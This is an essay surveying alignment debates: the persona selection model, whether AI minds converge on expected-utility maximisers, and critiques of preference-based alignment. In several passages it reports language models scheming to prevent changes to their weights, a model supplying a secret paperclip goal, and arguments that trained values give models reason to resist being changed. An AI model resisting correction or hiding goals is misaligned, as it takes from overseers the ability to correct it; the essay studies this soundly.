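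The persona view is also hard to falsify. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it was, answered that it wasn't, and then apologised and said it was. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was trying and failing to portray a consistent character. They may be right, but if every inhuman answer counts as a failed portrayal, behaviour can't refute the theory. They do say the view would be weakened if much longer reward training gave language models goals that don't belong to a persona. This might happen, because networks that learn chess or Go from reward alone acquire skilled, goal-directed play without any human characters to draw on. They saw no sign of it during 2025, when such training grew substantially. A comment on *the persona selection model* describes an intermediate possibility, in which heavy reward training distorts the existing persona rather than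 replacing it with a new one.

### Is the maximiser one option among several?

If language models take their characters from text, they may also have learned from it how an AI is supposed to behave. Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, raises this possibility in *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* She uses "VNM agent" to mean an agent that maximises the expected value of a fixed utility function forever. Language models sometimes act a little like this, for example by scheming to prevent changes to their weights. Salamon asks whether any sufficiently intelligent mind would become a VNM agent or whether the models are imitating people's predictions about them. She suggests a third explanation, that the models are developing into something else that resembles a maximiser in places, as a small patch of a sphere looks flat.

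There is some evidence of imitation. Anthropic researchers wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, including a remark about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued by writing that the goal was to make paperclips. Paperclips are the standard example in stories about AI takeover, and it is very unlikely that training rewarded an interest in them. But the researchers' words had already implied a secret goal, so the model only had to supply a plausible one. An experiment by Tice and colleagues in 2026 is more informative. Adding descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to the text a model first learned from made the resulting assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved systems made it behave better. What models read about AI therefore affects how they act, though this doesn't show that it explains all their maximiser-like behaviour.

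Steven Byrnes offered Salamon a simpler explanation. Training a model to be helpful and honest may also give it a preference for staying that way, which is a reason to resist being changed. On his account, a mind acts somewhat like a maximiser whenever it cares about the future, as any intelligent mind must to some extent. It would act exactly like one only if it cared solely about the distant future. Byrnes sees no good argument that reflection will lead a mind to care only about the future. Someone who wants to be honest will usually reject a plan to stop caring about honesty, because the plan looks bad by her present standards.

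He does expect agents that care only about the distant future to have more effect on it than other agents, all else equal. Salamon doubts that such agents would therefore take over. An agent that wanted only to map a single branch of mathematics might get more done by creating researchers who loved mathematics in general, since researchers who didn't would need too much supervision.

Salamon guesses that several simple patterns could each be stable for a time, because minds that believe in a pattern get better at following it. Her example of an alternative is an economy, which becomes more capable over the years without a fixed utility function. An economy can also violate independence. Suppose a town's farmers and builders have equal wealth, and then a risk of flooding appears. The builders, who have more to lose, spend half their money on flood defences from abroad. If no flood comes, the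 farmers now have twice as much money as the builders and more say in what the town produces. The risk of a flood has therefore changed what the town produces even when no flood comes.

Salamon calls economies only a possible example because she knows of no mathematics that shows how an economy would protect itself from thieves or invaders. She also knows of none that shows how a maximiser would stop new goals from taking over parts of its mind. Other stable patterns could also be deadly to people. To distinguish convergence from imitation, researchers would need capable systems that have never read about maximisers. The networks that play Sokoban and chess have never read about them. These networks learned to look ahead but, as far as anyone has found, did not learn to score whole plans on one fixed scale. However, they are far too simple to show what a more intelligent mind would become.

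### Preferences as a basis for alignment

One reader replied to Salamon with the example of designing a vase. The designer wants it to be strong, light, cheap and beautiful, but she doesn't know how much strength she would give up for beauty until she has held several versions. If an engineer asks her for a formula at the start, she will have to guess, and the engineer will optimise the design for that guess.

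Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a similar point about AI alignment in general in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a utility function fitted to someone's choices leaves out the reasons and values behind them. It also can't represent values that the person has no way of trading off against each other. They acknowledge that modelling people as maximisers has been "wildly successful" in economics, but think AI developers rely on it too much.

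Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise the logit model of noisy choice, which developers commonly use to infer what people want. It makes the probability of a choice c proportional to exp(β × EU(c)), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. Real mistakes are often systematic, and this noise term can't represent that. A system could learn people's biases along with their preferences, but choices alone don't determine both. Reversing the signs of both β and the utilities leaves every probability the same. If a woman nearly always picks tea over coffee, two descriptions therefore fit her choices equally well: she likes tea and seldom makes a mistake, or she likes coffee and nearly always picks the wrong drink. They note that even a preference for simpler models doesn't rule out the second description. They recommend resource-rational models, which limit the mistakes a person could plausibly make. Such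 models would help only if researchers independently measured how much time and effort thinking takes.

They also reject expected utility as a standard for how AI systems should choose, because a rational agent need not satisfy it, for reasons like those in Thornley's work on incomplete preferences, and an agent that does satisfy it may still want something terrible. They propose that the people a system affects negotiate standards suited to its role, and that the system follow those standards rather than one person's preferences or an average of everyone's. A general-purpose assistant would try to meet the standards for a good assistant, much as a doctor tries to meet the standards of medicine even when a patient would prefer a different prescription.

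This avoids having to find a single utility function for a person who may not have one. Trade-offs remain, because an assistant sometimes has to choose between being frank and being kind, and its role may not determine how much of one to give up for the other. If the assistant makes such choices consistently, a utility function might describe its behaviour within that role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can accept this, but they object to assuming that one function must cover everything the assistant does, or could replace the reasons behind the standards.
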